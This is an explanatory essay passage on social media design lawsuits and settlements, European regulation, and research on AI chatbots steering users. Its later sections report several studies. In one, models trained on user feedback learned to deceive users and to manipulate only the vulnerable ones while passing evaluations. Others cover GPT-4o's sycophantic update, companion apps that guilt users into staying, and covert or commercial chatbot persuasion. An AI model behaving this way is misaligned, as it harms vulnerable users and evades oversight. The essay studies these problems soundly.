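1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
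3. Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given one?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming her?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions, and to the same questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court form for YouTube. They could do so without finding an intention to addict anyone. For the third and fourth questions, they didn't even have to find knowledge, because "should have known" is enough.

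The jury went further on a second *Verdict Form*, finding clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, malice can mean either intent to injure or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of others' safety. The form put all three terms into one question, so the answer doesn't show which the jurors had in mind. The finding therefore supports the view that the companies knowingly ignored a danger, but it doesn't establish that they planned to create compulsive users.

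Huamani and Ortutay report that two of the 12 jurors consistently sided with the companies, but only nine had to agree on each claim. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said its data showed her watching Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos, for about a minute a day on average. The jury could accept much of this and still find against the companies, because a substantial factor need not be the main one.

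The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Meta's share of $4.2 million is about what the company took in every 11 minutes in 2025. The award matters more as a guide to about 2,000 related lawsuits than as a cost to Meta. But a verdict about one heavily affected person can't show how many others a design harms, and lawyers choose test cases for their value as tests, so the plaintiffs aren't a random sample of users.

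In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube did the same less than a week later (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

A second Los Angeles test case, brought by an 18-year-old and a 16-year-old, ended without a verdict. Meta settled with the older plaintiff during jury selection, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, their lawyers told Reuters (*Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

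### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case also stopped before a jury could decide it. On 26 August 2026, eight days after a trial began in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by most American states that it had designed features to addict children and hidden the danger. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The agreement needed court approval and did not settle thousands of suits by individuals and school districts.

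The design terms are more informative than the money, because they show which features the states considered most harmful and which ones Meta was willing to change. California's attorney general lists many of them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). For users under 18, Meta must

- limit use to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit,
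- block access from midnight to 6 a.m., again unless a parent allows it,
- silence notifications overnight and during school hours,
- hide the number of likes and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and
- offer a feed that doesn't use personal data.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026), adds that Meta must prompt teenagers with a clear option to turn off autoplay. Meta must also interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes of total use, with pauses that become longer and more prominent.

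These pauses resemble the breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues propose to distinguish wanted use from impulse, so Meta will collect good evidence on how much teenage use is unwanted, but the public may never see it. An independent auditor will have access to the company's data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

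The settlement doesn't change most of the ranking system. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that it doesn't address infinite scroll. The personalised feed stays on unless a teenager turns it off. Béjar told Fortune (2026) that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and that a teenager who stops at two hours may still be distressed because the design leaves them craving more. If teenagers use Instagram about as much as the average in Meta's milestones, the two-hour limit will affect only the heaviest users, though compulsive use probably hurts them most.

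Meta will pay about $5 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta's daily limit for teenagers would then also fall to one hour, and its night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another.

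That argument serves Meta's interests, but it fits Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which the cap that helps users covers every platform. In making it, Meta also concedes that users spend less time on its platforms when it shows restraint, at least if it acts alone.

The settlement is a moderate penalty. The guaranteed $12 billion, spread over ten years, is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. If the states' allegations were true, a company that considered only money might still conclude that the design earned more than the settlement cost.

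### Amazon's cancellation page

In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had tricked people into joining Prime, its paid membership scheme, and deliberately made it hard to leave. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. By the Commission's count, cancelling took four pages and six clicks, with 15 options along the way. Internal messages described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer", and the Commission alleged that executives slowed or rejected simpler designs because those designs reduced Amazon's revenue.

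Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking people's billing details before telling them all the terms. In September 2025, days into the trial, the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, including $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must now give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

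This case was simpler than the ones about feeds because a person who clicks "cancel" has already stated a considered preference, and a court can see that the next five clicks work against it. Someone scrolling at midnight has stated no such preference, so a court must work out from testimony and expert opinion whether they wanted to stop. The remedy is also simpler, since a cancellation page should be short, while nobody knows how long a feed should hold a person's attention.

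Amazon's alleged method also didn't require predicting anyone's mood. The case strongly supports the weakest version of the steering claim, that companies sometimes exploit people's weaknesses for money, but it adds little to the argument that personalisation makes this possible.

### Where European law draws the line

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

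The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, and according to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm. This partly settles in law what philosophers dispute about intent. But the preamble also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising, and the ban's other conditions are hard to meet. A regulator would struggle to show that watching one more video was a decision the viewer would not otherwise have made, or that it did significant harm. The ban fits a system that persuades someone to hand over their savings much better than it fits an ordinary feed.

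The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Under this second duty, the Commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to exploit anyone. A company that never looks for evidence of compulsive use can't plead ignorance, because failing to look is itself a breach.

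The Commission used this duty against TikTok in February 2026, when it issued preliminary findings on addictive design, the regulators' term for features said to cause compulsive or excessive use. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change how it recommends videos.

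TikTok called the findings categorically false and entirely meritless. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in July and more against TikTok in November. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, as much as it guaranteed the American states over ten years.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban deceptive interfaces but give users controls over addictive features. The difference makes sense if people sometimes want those features. Users don't benefit from a misleading button, but autoplay is convenient for someone watching a series, and regulators can't tell from the design alone which viewers would rather not have it.

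Most of the American adults in Allcott and colleagues' study set themselves limits when they had a good tool, which suggests that controls can work. TikTok's time limit, by Kentucky's account, was a weak tool and had little effect. The proposal's effect will therefore depend on whether companies are allowed to make the controls easy to forget, and on what the default settings are.

Lawmakers have also struggled to define what makes a design addictive. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Senate, covers any feature that encourages minors to use a platform more often or for longer, which would include a better search function. The bill defines compulsive use more narrowly, as persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major part of life, such as sleeping or learning. New York's law on children's feeds defines an "addictive feed" as one that uses data about the viewer to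 select which users' posts to show, with some exceptions, regardless of the feed's effects. A company can easily tell whether that definition applies, but it covers a personalised feed that nobody overuses and misses a slot-machine game that treats every player alike.

### Whether the science supports the verdicts

Techdirt, a technology blog that has often criticised Meta, objects to the American cases partly on the ground that experts do not accept the idea of social media addiction on which the verdicts rely (*The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise*, 2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also argues that addiction is not established.

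This is a good objection to the word "addiction", since Anderson and Wood found that far fewer people were at risk of clinical addiction than felt addicted. But the Los Angeles verdict form covered negligence, danger and harm, and didn't mention addiction. A product can harm someone through a habit that falls short of a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues found that adults used social media more than they would have chosen in advance, and this finding didn't depend on classifying any of them as ill.

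The critics have a stronger point about whether the design causes depression. Cutting back for a few weeks did not clearly change depression among those adults. The Los Angeles jury relied instead on K.G.M.'s history, her testimony and conflicting expert testimony. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) sent the case to trial. In it, Judge Carolyn Kuhl agreed with Google that the issues of causation were "undeniably complex" and left them to the jury. A jury can reach a reasonable conclusion about one person's life from such evidence, but that doesn't answer the scientific question.

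### Separating design from speech

Techdirt also objects that the lawyers relabelled editorial choices as defects. Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Techdirt argues that treating the presentation of posts as faulty product design effectively removes that protection without repealing the law. ITIF likewise doubts that courts can separate design from speech. The harm seems to depend on the content, since an endless feed of dull posts would not keep anyone up at night.

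Kuhl rejected this argument before the trial. She reasoned that infinite scroll can harm users by drawing them into compulsive viewing, whatever the posts contain, and that a company doesn't escape responsibility for a feature just because the harm also required content. She told the jurors not to consider the content of the posts. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts similarly ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect platforms from claims about their own design. However, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Kuhl's court held that social media platforms are not products, so the product liability claims never reached the jury.

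Her reasoning works well for autoplay and notifications. A company can switch autoplay off for a random group, show everyone the same videos and measure the effect of autoplay alone. Ranking is harder to separate from speech, because choosing which post comes first is a choice about content. A rule against ranking by predicted watch time would change what people see as well as how long they stay.

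In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated selecting posts under a platform's own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. Critics of steering object to this kind of feed. A company that says its ranking only reflects what users do will find it harder to argue that the ranking expresses the company's own views.

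Courts can treat even small features as speech. In 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law restricting personalised feeds for minors, but blocked a rule hiding like counts by default because it regarded the rule as a restriction on content. Meta has now agreed under its settlement to hide like counts from teenagers.

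## Whether chatbots make the steering stronger

The features at issue in these lawsuits, such as autoplay and like counts, present material that other people made. To keep a tired viewer watching, a recommender system can only choose among existing videos, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT can write a sentence for that person at that moment and adjust the next one based on the reply.

People also tell chatbots outright that they are lonely or have had a bad day, whereas a feed has to infer their mood from how they scroll. A chatbot service with a memory can draw on what they said last month too. This would make it easier to find the weak moments that worry Calo.

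Developers can also train chatbots on approval. They first train a language model on a vast amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. The ratings can come from paid reviewers, other software or users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Pressing a button is more deliberate than lingering on a video, so ratings may reflect what users want better than watch time does. But people sometimes approve of a reply because it flatters them.

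### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model could learn from such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then ran another round.

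| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them tried it |
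| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. That isn't very surprising, because the researchers had arranged for flattery and deceit to earn good ratings, and they call the third setting unrealistic. The more important result came when they made most of the users sensible.

In this version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. Giving everyone sound advice would please 98 users in 100, and encouraging everyone would please two. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training on ratings favours learning to do so, even if the second group is tiny.

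The model could do this because each simulated user came with a short description, and the descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the descriptions differed in other ways.

Nobody had to choose which users to target. The harm was also hard to detect, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, it stopped the model from lying about bookings but taught it to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to notice.

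Russell's worry about recommender systems depends on software that plans ahead. These conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the model received its reward immediately. Training on approval can therefore teach a model to manipulate people even if it has no long-term plan to change them.

The study shows what training does if some people give a thumbs-up to advice that harms them and the model can recognise those people. No real people took part, so the study can't show how many would do this.

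### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem affected real users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people but was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

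The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used in training. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also says the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so in general.

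Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This is one of the clearest real cases of a faulty measure doing harm without anyone setting out to manipulate users. Users approved of the replies, and training on their approval made the model worse. Greed explains it less well, since ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time and OpenAI quickly withdrew a version that its test users had liked. However, a company that sells subscriptions also profits when people enjoy its product. The account is also OpenAI's own, and it omits how much the ratings rose and how many people acted on bad advice.

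OpenAI promised to hold back future models over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The flattery was so obvious that the company recognised it within days. If the update had flattered only the most dependent 2% of users, it might have lasted much longer.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

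Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps write when a user tries to leave. A goodbye is useful evidence because, like a click on "cancel", it shows what the user wants to do next.

The researchers had software pose as a user, exchange four rounds of messages with an app and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of them, 37% of the replies to the goodbye (374 of 1,000) used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or describing the companion grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness and run by a public benefit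 corporation, never used such a tactic.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
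| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The widely quoted finding that these tactics raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from the last row. The multiple is large because hardly anyone kept writing after a polite farewell. The hint added about 80 seconds, which would come to about eight hours a year if it worked every night.

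Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger explained much of the extra writing after the other replies. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user said again that they were leaving. A company that counted messages would have recorded these attempts to leave as engagement.

An important weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. Some may have been happy to continue, whereas a real user who says goodbye probably wants to leave. The audit of the apps also can't show that anyone planned the replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and Character.ai's users create its characters, so a user may have made one jealous on purpose. But a company can still decide whether its characters may reply this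 way, as Flourish shows.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy plea and 74 after the arm-grabbing. After the hint, the tactic that kept people longest, it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. The hint therefore caused no measurable backlash, much like the mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested. But people judged only one exchange, and they would probably tire of a companion that hinted every night that it had more to say.

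### Liking less and wanting more

A longer trial offers better evidence about repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest, which they call "relationship-seeking", joked, described feelings of its own and expressed interest in a bond with the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

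In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. People's sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Those who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

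Liking and wanting therefore diverged on average, but only 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points. When people also used the warm versions to discuss emotional and personal matters, the estimate rose to one in 11.

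These results resemble the steering claim, in which people are drawn back to something they no longer enjoy, but "wanting" here mostly means self-reported sadness. The researchers set how often everyone talked to the chatbot, so they couldn't observe overuse as Allcott and colleagues did. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and people can be sorry to lose something they haven't overused.

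People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put many of them off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level of warmth. They warn that developers who rely on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people will keep liking a warm chatbot. Companies have the same problem with two-week A/B tests.

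Some participants talked to versions that could use their earlier conversations. They noticed this memory, but it had almost no effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their well-being. The warm versions seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot had no memory.

### How well chatbots persuade

The strongest evidence of chatbots' power comes from persuasion experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with skilled people in typed conversations about British policy. The AI models moved people's agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours.

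Speed explains much of the AI's advantage. The models wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell when they were false.

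In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Persuading people to give money is closer to what a seller wants than changing their political opinions, although many donors were probably glad to have given.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision about donating had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading may not matter to a seller, because an impulse to buy only has to last until the buyer pays.

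Personal data adds little to a chatbot's power to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and others tested three ways of personalising a chatbot's arguments. They put the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on people's opinions, politics and demographic details, and used such details to select the most persuasive reply. The gains were all small compared with those from using larger models or training models to persuade.

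That result fits poorly with Zuboff's emphasis on surveillance. A chatbot seems to persuade mainly by supplying many arguments quickly, which it can do for a stranger. But political arguments are a poor test of Calo's theory about weak moments.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

All of these experiments paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the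 conversation offered a natural opening.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, people in another group each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, and this moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

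One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, though, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

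The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight away, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade. But fading probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no clear effect either.

Covert persuasion also had a small commercial drawback. People in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased, and their willingness to keep using it was 0.11 standard deviations lower. They sent about as many messages as other users during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to take part.

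This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of people's politics by altering a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about selling. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but someone who asks which running shoes to buy is inviting the chatbot to influence a purchase.

### When people ask what to buy

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested that situation in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. One book in five, picked at random, was secretly "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading language models, whose instructions varied by group.

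The last column gives people's average score for spotting the promotion. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that actually were, or zero if they noticed nothing.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
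| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little more effect than putting them first in search results, so most of the chatbot's effect came from what it wrote. Labels barely weakened this effect, and the small difference could be chance. Hiding the intention made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still much more persuasive than placement alone.

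Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by offering them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Most people stuck with their decision after learning which books were sponsored, though about 5 percentage points fewer kept the book in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

This suggests that the chatbot steered people toward books they did not disown. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average. Most participants also valued their book at less than a dollar, and people who barely mind which book they get are easy to steer. Real sponsors may promote worse products, as Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found with advertisements on websites.

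Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier test of sponsored recommendations on twelve language models and found that one short request from the user removed the bias in every model. But the request doesn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and people have to suspect a bias before they think to ask.

A company could also steer people without meaning to. *TourMart* (2026), a paper about AI travel agents that earn commission, points out that an A/B test of bookings can't show whether an agent matched customers with a better trip or pushed them towards a worse one that pays more commission.

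### What the companies earn and promise

At the end of 2026, OpenAI earned money from subscriptions, businesses, developers who pay by usage, and advertisements. It announced the advertisements in January, placing them below ChatGPT's answers for free users and subscribers on an $8-a-month plan, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app.

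By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using ChatGPT ads, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports. ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is still a small fraction of Meta's advertising revenue.

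*ChatGPT Shows Ads* also lists ecommerce among OpenAI's sources of revenue. Like the travel agents in *TourMart*, a chatbot company that earned a commission on each sale would have a direct interest in what its chatbot recommends.

Advertising gives a chatbot company a reason to want longer conversations. Language models are expensive to run, so a subscriber who pays a fixed fee costs the company more the longer they chat. When answers carry advertisements, a longer conversation has room for more of them. OpenAI lets free users turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

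In its principles, OpenAI makes two promises that directly address the steering claim: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*). MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* calls the second a notable departure from most platforms that depend on advertising. Reece, a blogger, doubts that promise will be easy to keep, because a company that makes money from ads will want to show more of them.

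The first promise matters a great deal because, in the book experiment, persuasive wording worked and placement had little effect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it selects advertisements separately from the system that writes the answers. If so, ChatGPT's advertisements resemble the book experiment's neutral placements much more than its persuasive chatbot.

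Advertisers can still benefit from what people reveal, despite that separation. A language model reads the conversation to suggest suitable advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the system interprets what a user wants over several messages before holding an auction. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the choice can also draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT if personalisation is on. OpenAI's *Ad policies* define a category of "personal vulnerability" that includes grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship, all of which people describe to chatbots in plain words.

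In March 2026, early in the pilot, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of users' trust. That is some evidence that people don't mind the ads, but it can't show whether they regret what they buy.

A company can keep a promise not to optimise for time spent and still train its models on users' approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or reward replies that bring people back the next day.

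Outsiders can't see which signals a company uses in training. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, wants regulators to require independent audits, make companies separate their advertising teams from those that train the models, and ban paid influence over answers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

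Such an audit would probably catch a secret instruction that applied to everyone. It could easily miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which gave sound advice to 98% of its users. To find that behaviour, auditors would have to pose as lonely, gullible and dependent people as well as ordinary users, much as New Mexico's investigators posed as children.
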